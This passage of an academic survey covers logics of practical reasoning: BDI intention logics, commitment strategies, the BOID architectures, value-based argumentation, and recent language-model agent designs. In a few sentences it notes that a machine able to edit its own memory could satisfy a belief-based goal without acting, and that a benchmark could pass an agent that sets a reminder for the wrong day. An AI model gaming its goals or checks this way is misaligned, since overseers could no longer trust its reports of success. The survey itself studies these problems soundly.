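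In his method, no argument for an action can defeat a factual argument. The method first finds the factual arguments that survive every objection. It then discards any argument for an action that faces an unanswered factual objection. Finally, it collects the remaining arguments into the largest sets that the agent can accept together. Bob's and Mary's reports defeat each other, so the method discards the argument for taking the train, but John can still choose between giving the talk and finishing the paper. If the railway company confirms that the trains are running, the argument for taking the train is restored.

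Bench-Capon objected that if every one of an agent's options rests on a disputed fact, this method leaves it with nothing it can rationally do. Prakken considers two solutions. John could calculate expected utilities, but often he will not have the numbers. Or the system could present every defensible option and let a user decide, but Prakken thinks this blurs the difference between conflicts over facts and conflicts over what to do. John has reason to phone the railway company because there is a true answer about whether the train will run. He can choose arbitrarily between writing the paper and giving the talk, since that question may have no true answer.

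Prakken accepts that the best combination depends on the context, and he thinks his own suits the law, where a court must establish the facts of a case before it chooses among their possible legal consequences. His combination seems too cautious where a mistake does little harm. If John could still catch the bus after finding no train at the station, he would lose little by going there first, and he could do so without believing that the train was running.

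### Thomason's reservations

Thomason was cautious about these logics from the beginning. He had no independent standard, such as a theory of what the formulas mean, for checking BD's rules, so he relied on examples and on BD's resemblance to Reiter's logic. The errors in the hiker example and the wish about the present show how much such a standard would help. He also admitted that he had no good ideas for implementing the system. A realistic agent would have too many wishes for anyone to enter by hand, and default logic has no way to infer new rules from old ones.

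Thomason wrote in a 2011 survey, and again in 2016, that he was "not altogether happy" with the theory. He did not explain why either time, though he still believed that turning wishes into practical goals was an important part of practical reasoning and a good subject for logic. His paper with Wassel identifies two more specific problems. Extensions come from winner-take-all contests between rules, so they miss compromises such as the dieter choosing a lighter dessert. A single priority ordering may also be too simple, because a desire's priority can reflect its emotional strength, the value of the outcome and the agent's sense of the risks, and these may not combine neatly.

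Another way to avoid the decaf problem is to change how desires enter the reasoning. Thomason's desire defaults, like his belief defaults, run forward and add the desired result to the agent's conclusions. Prakken contrasts this with an *abductive* style, in which the agent reasons backward from a result it wants to an action that could produce it. A diner who wants decaf, and who knows that ordering it works if the restaurant has it, can reason back to ordering and to the condition that decaf is available. He would still need to check that condition before he had reason to believe it. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) use abduction to deliberate about goals in *BOID\**, a successor to the BOID architecture, which had extended Thomason's approach to cover obligations and intentions.

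## How belief constrains goals and intentions in logics of agency

BD and BDP prevent wishful thinking by controlling how an agent draws its conclusions. BDI logics instead specify which combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions a rational agent may have. They grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits the agent and limits what it still has to consider. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) gives the example of a lecturer who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow. Once he also intends to drive there, he has no reason to look at train timetables.

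### Goals as chosen worlds

These logics use *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, including the past and future. An agent has a set of belief worlds, which are those consistent with its beliefs, and a set of goal worlds. It believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds, and its goals are whatever is true in all its goal worlds. An agent that is unsure whether it will rain has some belief worlds with rain and some without.

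Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990) gives an early and influential account of how belief constrains goals. Each world in its model has a single future, and its realism constraint requires every goal world to be a belief world, so the agent chooses among futures it considers possible. A hiker who is sure she will get wet has no belief world in which she stays dry, so staying dry cannot be her goal.

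Unfortunately, whatever is true in all the belief worlds is also true in any selection from them, so

BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ).

Getting wet is therefore one of the hiker's goals, and anyone who expects the sun to rise has the sunrise as a goal. The standard example is a patient who wants a tooth filled and is sure that fillings hurt. In some of her belief worlds she goes to the dentist, gets the filling and suffers, and in the others she stays at home. If she chooses the worlds with the filling, she also chooses the pain. This *side-effect problem* matters because goals guide planning, and an agent that really had pain as a goal would look for another way to get hurt if the filling turned out to be painless.

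Cohen and Levesque's answer is that an intention is more than a goal. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, the definition has three layers:

- An *achievement goal* is something the agent wants to become true and believes is not true yet.
- A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that the goal is achieved or never will be.
- An *intention* is a persistent goal that the agent believes some action of its own will achieve.

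The patient's pain may fail the second condition. If she hears of an anesthetic that might work, she can stop choosing worlds with pain, even though she has not yet suffered and still thinks she might. But this depends on her changing her mind about fillings. Rao and Georgeff (1991) point out in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that a patient who always believes that fillings hurt must still choose worlds with pain.

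### Strong realism and the filled tooth

Rao and Georgeff solve the problem by making each world a tree, with one past and a branching future. The branches within a world represent what the agent could do and how its attempts could turn out. The agent has several belief worlds when it is uncertain which tree it is in. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. A *sub-world* is a tree with some branches removed and the facts otherwise unchanged.

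Their condition, *strong realism*, is that every belief world must have a goal world among its sub-worlds. Every goal world must likewise have a sub-world that is an intention world. It follows that an agent can have a goal only if it believes that the goal is an option. (The names are confusing, because Meyer and colleagues use "strong" for Cohen and Levesque's constraint.)

In the simplest version of the dentist case, the patient has one belief world and two goal worlds:

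| World | Branches |
|---|---|
| Belief world | dentist: filling and pain; home: neither |
| First goal world | dentist: filling and pain |
| Second goal world | dentist: filling without pain |

The first goal world is the belief world without the branch on which she stays at home, so strong realism holds. The filling happens in both goal worlds and is therefore a goal. The pain is missing from the second, so it is not a goal, even though she is certain she will feel it. She can still use that belief in her planning, for example by bringing a painkiller.

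She believes the second goal world is impossible. A natural reading is that it records her indifference to the pain itself, since a painless filling would suit her just as well. But strong realism permits this extra world without requiring it. If a modeller leaves it out, pain is inevitable in the only remaining goal world and becomes a goal again. The logic can represent the difference between wanting and merely expecting, but the modeller has to supply that difference by including the extra world.

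Strong realism also deals with wishes about the present, which left the BDP robot without a plan. A sub-world keeps the facts of the original, so a robot cannot have the goal that the mail has already arrived unless it believes that it has. An agent can still want to change a present fact. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) gives the example of an agent that believes a fence is white and desires it to be green. The belief and the desire are compatible because the desire is about a later time, and the agent can paint the fence.

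Rao and Georgeff's axiom only requires an agent that has a goal to believe the goal is an option. Using the axiom as a rule of inference, however, would repeat the mistake of the diner who concluded that there was decaf. A diner who adopts the goal without the belief could satisfy the axiom either by dropping the goal or by convincing himself that the restaurant has decaf. A program therefore also needs a procedure that checks the belief before the program adopts the goal.

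### Bratman's asymmetry thesis

Bratman's *asymmetry thesis* is that intending to do something while believing one will not do it is irrational, but intending to do it without believing one will can be rational. *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* (Fasli, 2001) lists nine principles that extend this thesis to every pairing of belief, desire and intention. Three require consistency, such as not intending what one believes to be impossible. The other six require that having one attitude does not automatically mean having another.

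Fasli compares three constraints. The third, *weak realism*, requires only that any two of the agent's sets of worlds overlap, so the agent must not want or intend what it believes cannot happen. All three constraints secure the consistency principles. They differ on the other six and on side effects:

| Constraint | What the agent cannot do | Avoids side effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | believe something without desiring it; believe it without intending it; desire it without intending it | no |
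| Strong realism | intend something without believing it achievable; intend it without desiring it; desire it without believing it achievable | yes |
| Weak realism | none of these | yes |

Realism gives its worst results in morally important cases. In Fasli's example, an agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Under realism, the agent must also intend to kill the children.

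The choice between strong and weak realism is harder. Consider a rescuer who doesn't know whether she is strong enough to lift a beam off someone. In one of her belief worlds she has the option of lifting it, but in another the beam is too heavy and no branch has her lifting it. Strong realism does not let her adopt lifting the beam as a goal, though trying is surely reasonable, because it requires her to believe that she can lift it, even if she doubts that she will. Weak realism lets her intend to lift it. Cohen and Levesque's definition is stricter than either, because it requires her to believe that some action of hers will succeed.

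In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) concede that their first logic captures only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis. Weak realism is very permissive, although it appears to do best on every criterion. A rescuer can intend to move a beam if it moves in just one belief world. Because the worlds carry no probabilities, the logic does not distinguish a rescuer with a 1% chance of success from one with a 99% chance. *BDI Agents*, a later paper by Rao and Georgeff, shows how to derive such worlds from a decision tree, then replaces the tree's probabilities and payoffs with yes-or-no values. They think this is useful when good estimates are unavailable.

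They also doubt that a single set of axioms suits every agent. Fasli agrees, and contrasts an air-traffic controller, which should avoid risk, with a stock-trading agent, which has to take some. Fasli also proposes four intermediate constraints for "bold" agents. One of them avoids all the side effects, and its only violation of the nine principles is that its agents desire everything they intend, which seems a minor flaw.

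### When new information should end an intention

An agent that has formed a reasonable intention may later learn something that counts against it. It might never get anything done if it reconsidered after every observation, but it would carry on with hopeless plans if it never did. Rao and Georgeff describe three *commitment strategies*. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An *open-minded* agent gives up when the intention is no longer one of its goals. The table applies these strategies to a robot that intends to bring someone coffee.

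| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee has been delivered | stops | stops | stops |
| There is no coffee in the building | continues | stops | stops |
| The person no longer wants coffee, so the robot loses the goal | continues | continues | stops |

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They assume that no intention lasts forever, and this agent can give one up only by coming to believe that it has achieved it. The theorem applies even when success is impossible, as when a robot intends to deliver coffee but there is none. Under strong realism, the robot must believe that success is possible for as long as it has the intention. It can therefore satisfy the axioms only if it does not believe that the coffee has run out, and later believes, falsely, that it has delivered some.

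In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent as one that rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. Such an agent engages in wishful thinking to protect its intention. It is sure to actually succeed only if its beliefs are also true, which Rao and Georgeff add as a separate axiom. They admit that even then the result does not depend on the agent acting intentionally.

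Single-minded commitment lets an agent drop an intention that it no longer considers achievable, but definitions differ on what the agent must believe first. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent may stop as soon as it *lacks* the belief that success is possible. Prakken's lecturer, who has heard from one friend that there is a train and from another that there is a strike, would have to give up his intention to take the train. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, he would keep the goal until he believed that he would never achieve it. A robot following Rao and Georgeff's version might abandon its task because of one faulty sensor reading, while one following Cohen and Levesque's might continue with very little chance of success. Neither version considers the resources needed to continue.

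An agent should sometimes drop an intention that it has not yet achieved but still could. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall, but then another student opens the door. Cohen and Levesque's full definition covers such cases by letting an agent drop a goal when the reason for it disappears. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means. Taken literally, this strategy would have the student climb the wall even though the door is open.

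An agent can also give up too early because it trusts its own plan. In the Little Nell problem, a rescuer intends to save Nell, a girl in mortal danger, infers that she will be safe, and so sees no need to save her. Branching time removes the problem, because the rescuer's belief that Nell is safe on the branches where he carries out the plan gives him no reason to think she is safe on the others.

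All these strategies depend on what the agent believes about its success, so it matters whether the agent can ever find out if it succeeded. Meyer and colleagues discuss a general who wants a message to reach an ally and is sure that he will never learn whether it did. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin proposed changing the goal in such cases from the message's arrival to the general's *believing* that it has arrived. He believes he can never reach that goal, so he does not adopt it. The proposal ensures that an agent can tell when it is finished, but a machine that could edit its own memory could achieve the new goal without sending anything.

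### BOID and the order of override

BDI logics define which combinations of attitudes are acceptable, but not how a program should arrive at one. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) extends Thomason's approach with an architecture that computes these combinations. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component containing default rules, and the obligations include promises and social norms. Broersen and colleagues count fifteen kinds of conflict, from a clash between two beliefs to one that involves all four components.

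The program starts with its observations, which no rule can override. It applies belief rules until none is left to apply. Then it applies one rule from another component, applies the belief rules to the result, and repeats until nothing changes. The program blocks any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted, so the component applied first takes precedence in a conflict.

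An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Beliefs come first in six of these, and Dastani and van der Torre call agents with such an order *realistic* in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (2002). A realistic agent is *stable* if its intentions override its desires, *selfish* if its desires override its obligations, and *social* if its obligations override its desires. An agent can be both stable and selfish, since these labels concern different pairs of components.

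In one example, an agent intends to attend a conference in Washington. If it goes, it is obliged to take a cheap room, and it desires a room close to the venue. It believes that no room is both cheap and close. The order BIOD (beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires) makes the agent stable and social, while BIDO, which puts desires before obligations, makes it stable and selfish.

| Step | BIOD | BIDO |
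|---|---|---|
| Apply the intention | go to Washington | go to Washington |
| Apply the next component | take a cheap room | take a close room |
| Return to the beliefs | the room is not close | the room is not cheap |
| Try the last component | the desire for a close room is blocked | the obligation to take a cheap room is blocked |

Both agents have the same beliefs about Washington hotels but reach different decisions. Without the return to the beliefs, nothing in the set {go, cheap room} would contradict a close room, and the social agent would plan for a cheap room beside the venue, which it believes does not exist.

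Feedback also lets an agent consider what a decision would lead to before making it. Broersen and colleagues describe a case where Al owes incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris. Deciding against Bob's task would create a duty to warn Bob, but the damage to Al's reputation may be a good reason not to decide that way. The fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues list some ways to select, including at random, and say all have drawbacks.

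The fixed order is also crude because it gives some values strict priority over others. A purely selfish agent, for example, would break any promise for the slightest desire. Dastani and van der Torre suggest dividing the components into smaller ones, so that some desires rank above certain obligations and others below them.

BOID applies every belief rule it can before any desire, so a hiker can no longer conclude, as she could in BD, that she will stay dry. But the diner who knows nothing about the restaurant still concludes that it has decaf, because the feedback that detected the impossible hotel room also returns his wish to the beliefs as if it were a fact.

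### What BOID* changes

Pandžić and colleagues trace the error to the direction of the rules. In BOID*, belief rules still run forward, but desire and obligation rules now run backward, from a purpose to whatever it requires. Pandžić and colleagues connect this with Anscombe's shopping list, and their notation represents the two directions of fit with arrows that point opposite ways.

A BOID* agent first reasons forward from its observations, using its beliefs and existing intentions. Separately, it reasons backward from its purposes. The diner no longer concludes that there is decaf, but forms a conditional intention to have some if it is available. This intention has no effect until he gets evidence that the restaurant serves decaf. If he firmly believes that it doesn't, he forms the intention not to have any. BOID* still doesn't make him ask the waiter, so he could wait indefinitely.

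The revision also gives reasons for an agent's priorities. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. In BOID, a designer would directly rank the rule for helping above the rule for meeting the friend. A BOID* agent traces the two actions back to the purposes of saving a life and keeping promises, and ranks those. It then forms an intention to help and reduces the priority of its earlier intention to zero. A designer still has to rank life above promises, but one such ranking can settle many conflicts between particular actions. Pandžić and colleagues work through these examples by hand and leave implementation for later.

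### Commitment in language-model agents

Since 2025, several researchers have applied these ideas, mostly in designs, to agents built around language models, which often plan in ordinary text and act by calling other software. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats a queue of planned tool calls as the agent's intentions. A filter controls which goals may enter the queue, for instance through a feasibility check or a person's approval, and so acts as a realism constraint. The system then carries out the plan unless new evidence, a failed precondition or excessive risk triggers reconsideration. This policy resembles single-minded commitment but adds a limit on risk, which Rao and Georgeff's axioms lack.

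According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), storing a task is not enough for commitment. The software must also record why the task is still active and which events would justify continuing, suspending or abandoning it. A coffee robot that stores only "bring coffee" cannot tell that the reason for the task is gone once the recipient leaves. *Proactive AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to a messaging assistant, which schedules future messages along with occasions for reconsidering them. It also has rules for what to do with those messages when something new happens or when one is due.

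Other designs divide the work between a language model and a conventional BDI program. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a system in which both the beliefs and the conditions for using a plan are written in ordinary language. A language-inference model judges whether the beliefs imply the conditions, and the program selects a plan accordingly. This design makes plans easier to write and change, but it checks them against beliefs using a learned model that can be wrong, where older systems used logic.

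*Empty Commitments* (2026) tests language-model agents directly, with a benchmark for promises they cannot keep. For example, an agent that promises to send a reminder tomorrow must have called a tool that can send one. The benchmark checks that the agent made such a call, but not that the call's details match the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong day could pass. Each test is a single exchange with simulated tools, so the benchmark can detect an agent that commits itself without the means to follow through, but not one that keeps or drops a commitment for bad reasons when the facts change.

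## Arguing from values while holding facts fixed

Most of the models so far describe one agent with one ranking of its options. But people who agree on the facts often rank their values differently. Two voters may both accept that higher taxes would increase equality and that lower taxes would encourage enterprise, and still vote for opposite policies. Formal argumentation represents the reasons on both sides and determines which ones each voter can accept.

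### Attack and defeat

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard model in 1995. His *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, with no other information about them. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members do not attack each other and together they attack every outside argument that attacks one of them. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of a larger one. Two arguments that attack each other produce two preferred extensions, with one argument in each, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them. If each of three arguments attacks the next in a circle, the only preferred extension is the empty set.

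Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, adds the values that arguments promote. Each argument has one value, and each *audience* has its own ranking of the values. Defeat then depends on the audience:

A defeats B for an audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's.

An attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds, but an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher than the attacker's. The voter who ranks equality first can ignore the attack from the argument about enterprise, and the other voter can ignore the reverse attack.

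To find what an audience can accept, one deletes every attack that fails for that audience and treats the rest as one of Dung's frameworks. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon proves that each audience then has exactly one preferred extension, which is never empty, as long as every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values. In each cycle, an argument with the lowest-ranked value present attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once no cycles remain, one can accept every argument that has no attackers, remove the arguments these defeat, and repeat until every argument has been accepted or removed.

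The proof assumes that the audience has ranked every pair of values. A voter who has not decided between equality and enterprise cannot ignore either attack, so there are again two preferred extensions.

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does, and *indefensible* if none does. An argument can be objectively acceptable even if another argument attacks it. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A promotes equality and the other two promote enterprise. An audience that prefers equality accepts A because C's attack on A fails. An audience that prefers enterprise accepts B because A's attack on B fails. B then defeats C, the only argument that attacks A, so this audience accepts A too.

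Checking whether a single audience accepts an argument is quick, but five values have 120 possible rankings. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether any audience accepts an argument is NP-complete in general. This complexity matters less in practice, because many disputes involve only two or three values.

### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon applies the method to a case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and uses some of hers. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? The dispute has six arguments:

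| | Argument | Value | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Hal may use another person's property to save his life | life | b, e |
| b | Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla | property | c |
| c | Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | life | d, f |
| d | Poverty is no defense against a charge of theft | property | a |
| e | Taking the insulin endangers Carla's life | life | b |
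| f | Nobody should save their own life by endangering another's | life | a |

For an audience that ranks life above property, the attack by b on e fails, so the audience accepts e. Since e and a both concern life, e defeats a. That leaves d and f with no attackers, and f defeats c. Nothing now defeats b, so the audience accepts b, d, e and f.

For an audience that ranks property above life, c's attack on b fails. The audience accepts b, which defeats both a and e. It can then accept d and f, which defeat c, so the arguments it finally accepts are b, d and f.

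Both audiences accept b, d and f, and neither accepts a or c. Bench-Capon concludes that, whichever value one prefers, Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it.

However, this agreement depends on the arguments' labels. Argument b attacks e because replacing the insulin would remove the danger to Carla. Although that is a claim about what would happen, an audience that puts life first can ignore it because b is labelled "property". If the attack succeeded for every audience, one that puts life first would face an unbroken cycle of five attacks (a on f, f on c, c on b, b on e, e on a) and could accept none of the six arguments.

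The agreement also depends on a fact about Carla. If she is a pharmacist who doesn't need insulin herself, argument e disappears. An audience that puts life first then accepts a and c, so Hal owes her nothing, while one that puts property first still accepts b, d and f.

### Truth as the highest value

In the pharmacist version, someone could object that another diabetic may depend on Carla's stock, and someone else could reply that she has plenty. The reply is a factual claim and promotes no value. In his 2002 paper, Bench-Capon assigns such a claim the value the audience ranks first, so that its attacks always succeed. But if that value is life, another argument that promotes life could still defeat the factual claim.

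The 2003 paper on persuasion introduces a separate value called "fact", which every audience must rank first. Later papers call it "truth". Bench-Capon argues that people may choose between life and property, but that denying facts is wishful thinking. The rule resembles the priority that Thomason gives to belief over desire, and it has a similar gap.

The gap appears when the facts are uncertain. In the 2003 version of the case, Carla is a diabetic again and may or may not have insulin to spare. Compensation is now an argument of its own, which answers both the complaint about property and the danger to Carla. "Carla has plenty" and "Carla does not have plenty" attack each other. Both have the value "fact", so both attacks succeed and each audience has two preferred extensions:

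| Ranking below fact | Carla has plenty | Carla does not have plenty |
|---|---|---|
| life above property | Hal was justified | Hal was not justified |
| property above life | Hal was justified | Hal was justified |

For an audience that puts property first, compensation answers both objections, so it makes no difference how much insulin Carla has. An audience that puts life first accepts that poverty can excuse Hal from paying. Compensation then no longer answers the objection about the danger to Carla, and the verdict depends on her supply.

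The rule lets this second audience believe whatever gives the verdict it wants, because ranking truth above every value does not settle a conflict between two claims about the truth. Bench-Capon, whose subject is persuasion, allows the listener to resolve an uncertain fact in whichever way suits them. The persuader cannot do the same, and needs an argument that appears in every preferred extension for every ranking. Otherwise the two of them must settle the fact before they argue about values.

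This is reasonable in a debate, where the persuader has the burden of proof. It is less useful to an agent deciding alone, which is both persuader and listener. Under Prakken's method, such an agent would accept neither claim. Bench-Capon's labels also contain no probabilities, so a rumor that Carla is short of insulin can block her doctor's report that she has plenty, unless someone removes the rumor from the framework.

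### An argument scheme in three stages

So far, someone has had to write each argument and choose its value by hand. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, base the arguments on a model of the situation instead. Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek had designed this type of model for systems with several agents. It contains:

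- a set of states, including a starting state, and the basic facts that hold in each;
- a set of agents, the actions available to each, and the states in which each action is possible;
- a function τ(q, j), which gives the state that follows when the agents perform the joint action j in state q.

A *joint action* is one action by each agent at the same time, whether or not the agents are cooperating. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a list of values and a function δ(q, q′, v), which records whether moving from state q to state q′ promotes value v, demotes it or does neither. An agent that learns something new about the effects of insulin should change the transition function τ, but one that comes to care more about property should change neither τ nor δ, because the ranking of the values is stored separately.

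An argument for an action has five parts. For Hal, they might be:

- *Circumstances*: Hal has no insulin and Carla has some.
- *Action*: Hal takes Carla's insulin.
- *Result*: Hal has insulin and Carla has none.
- *Goal*: Hal stays alive.
- *Value*: life.

This pattern is an *argument scheme*, and it supports its conclusion only until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen *critical questions* that can produce objections. They also divide practical reasoning into three stages, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, assign each question to one of them:

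| Stage | What the agent does | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | builds the transition system | 8 | Is the action possible? |
| Settling the facts | decides which state it is in and what the others will do | 2 | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? |
| Choosing the action | compares the arguments using its ranking of values | 7 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes another value? |

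Despite its name, the second stage does not settle every factual question. In the first stage, the agent decides whether insulin would keep Hal alive, as well as which values are relevant.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the stages to British road policy. The government wants to reduce road deaths and can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing. Cameras intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom, and education costs money. Compliance with the law is also a value in the model, but it comes last in all the rankings below. The main uncertainty is whether drivers would slow down and, if they did, whether fewer people would die.

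| Ranking | Drivers slow down and deaths fall | Drivers keep speeding |
|---|---|---|
| budget, life, freedom | cameras, to save lives | cameras, to help the budget |
| budget, freedom, life | nothing | cameras, to help the budget |
| freedom, life, budget | education | education |

(Atkinson and Bench-Capon also assign education to an audience that ranks freedom first and budget above life. By their own definitions, the cost would then rule education out.)

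The government's values determine which row applies, but they should not determine the column. A government that wants cameras has a motive to predict that drivers will slow down, because it can then present the cameras as a way to save lives.

### Acting before the facts are known

An agent sometimes has to act before it can settle the facts. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Hal knows whether he can afford to compensate Carla but not whether she can afford to replace the insulin herself. The values are each person's life and freedom, and a person loses freedom by running out of money. On the impartial ranking, the two lives are equal and both come above the two freedoms.

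Atkinson and Bench-Capon require Hal to consider every state he might be in. An action is justified only if it belongs to every preferred extension in all those states. If Hal has money, he is justified in taking the insulin. He must compensate Carla if she has no money and may do so if she has some, so compensating her is the only way he can be sure of acting well.

If Hal has no money, the impartial ranking does not settle what he should do. Taking the insulin is right if Carla can buy more, but wrong if she can't, because she would die. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call taking it morally excusable but not morally correct, since refusing would be a pointless sacrifice if Carla turned out to have money.

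This rule improves on letting the agent choose its facts, because Hal cannot justify taking Carla's insulin by assuming that she is rich. But it ignores how likely she is to be rich. Let p be the probability that she can buy more insulin. An average of 1 − p people die if Hal takes hers, compared with one if he leaves it. An agent that only wanted to minimize expected deaths would take the insulin whenever p was above zero. Someone who thinks it worse to cause a death than to allow one might still refuse.

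### Why a goal promotes a value

In the 2007 system, the function δ labels a move as promoting a value but does not include the reason. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later derive these labels from rules that connect goals with values. An agent can want to make something true, keep it true, make it false or keep it false. It can work out its goals from its values and its present situation, so it does not need a stored list of desires like a BDI agent's. For example, an agent that values happiness has the goal of ending its thirst when it is thirsty, but not after it has had a drink.

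The rules also show where two agents disagree. Mary and Jane can each take a job abroad that would make them rich and famous but separate them from their partners. They agree on these facts, and both value happiness. Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, while Mary's is that living apart from a partner demotes it. They therefore give the same move opposite labels, and with the rules written out they can argue about which label is right.

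Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat such rules as mostly subjective. But Jane is at least partly predicting whether she would be happy in a long-distance relationship, and she could be wrong. If she labels the move as promoting happiness because she wants the job, that is wishful thinking. Ranking truth first does not catch this, because her prediction is part of a value label, not a factual argument.

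Even agents with the same values in the same order may choose differently. If two people both rank money above leisure, one who already has enough money will refuse overtime that the other, who always wants more, would accept.

### Looking more than one move ahead

The original scheme considers only the next state. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this limitation with the example of a chess player who can force a draw immediately. The player could instead make a safe move, which keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake, or an adventurous move, which could lead to a win or a loss. Judged by the next state alone, the safe move only wastes time, because its advantage, a chance of winning at no risk, appears one move later.

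They therefore add reasons about later states. An action can *enable* a goal on the next move, *risk* losing something the agent already has, *ensure* that a goal is achieved, or *prevent* it. The agent can now argue for the safe move because it enables a win, and against the adventurous move because it risks a loss. How the agent should weigh these reasons depends on how likely its opponent is to make a mistake, which the scheme does not represent.

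The same paper replaces the single scheme with a set of linked ones. Separate arguments support the claims that the circumstances hold, that the action is possible and that it promotes the value. Each must hold in every state the agent might be in. An objection to a factual claim attacks the argument for that claim, and the agent cannot dismiss the objection by citing a preference.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that moral rules could work similarly. In the ordinary framework, an agent can ignore a moral objection by ranking money above morality. If the objection is instead an undercutting defeater, which breaks the link between promoting a value and having a reason to act, the agent has to answer it. This would have stopped the highway engineer from putting salary above ethics. Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubt that agents should always be bound this way.

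### Other agents and expected utility

The result of a joint action depends on what everyone does. In the early papers, an agent argues for the joint action it hopes for, and then has to defend its assumption that the others will play their part. To do that, it needs to know their beliefs and values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, remove this requirement by giving the agent's own values numerical weights and calculating

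EU = p × u(hoped-for result) + (1 − p) × u(worst result),

where p is the probability that the others act as the agent hopes.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon measure gains and losses against the payoff of 1 that a player can always secure by defecting.

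Suppose an agent cares half as much about the other player's money as about its own. If both cooperate, it gains 2 and counts the other's gain of 2 as 1, for a total of 3. If it cooperates and the other defects, it loses 1 but counts the other's gain of 4 as 2, for a total of 1. If it defects against a cooperator, it gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and if both defect it gets 0. The expected utilities are therefore:

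- cooperating: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- defecting: 3.5p

Cooperating and defecting are equally good when p is two thirds. The agent should cooperate if p is lower and defect if it is higher. An agent that cares only about its own money should defect whatever p is. If the agent in the example would also feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator, and gives this guilt a weight of 1, it should always cooperate.

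In these last two cases, the agent needs no belief about the other player. In the first case, it has to judge whether p exceeds two thirds. When more than two results are possible, the formula gives only a lower bound, so the action with the higher value may not be the better one.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also compare their method with experiments on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. They give generosity a high weight for the Lamelara, Indonesian whale hunters who work in large crews, and predict an equal split, which was the Lamelara's most common offer. But they chose the weights from their own impressions of each society, after the results had been published. They acknowledge that a proper test would measure people's values before predicting their offers.

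### Choosing between whole plans

In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) apply arguments about values to whole plans. They first use modal logic, without considering values, to check which sequences of actions achieve the goal, and only those sequences count as plans. The formula □ₐ□ᵦp means that p is true after the agent performs action a and then action b.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a pharmacy. Its values, from most to least important, are safety, its own good condition and privacy. It has three routes:

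| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through a neighbor's garden | nothing | privacy |
| By the path, crossing the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| By the path and the crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

Each value that a plan promotes gives an argument for it, and each value it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacked argument's value is more important than the attacker's. The robot takes the third route because no argument defeats the one that this route promotes safety.

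The method always favors a plan that promotes the most important value, unless the plan also demotes a value of equal rank. The robot would therefore choose the crosswalk even if the water were certain to destroy it, because the model records only that a value is demoted, not by how much. Even if a plan achieves the goal and does no harm, the robot has no argument for choosing it unless the plan also promotes a value on the list. For example, if the garden belonged to the robot's owner and privacy were not an issue, the robot would still have no argument for taking the shortcut.

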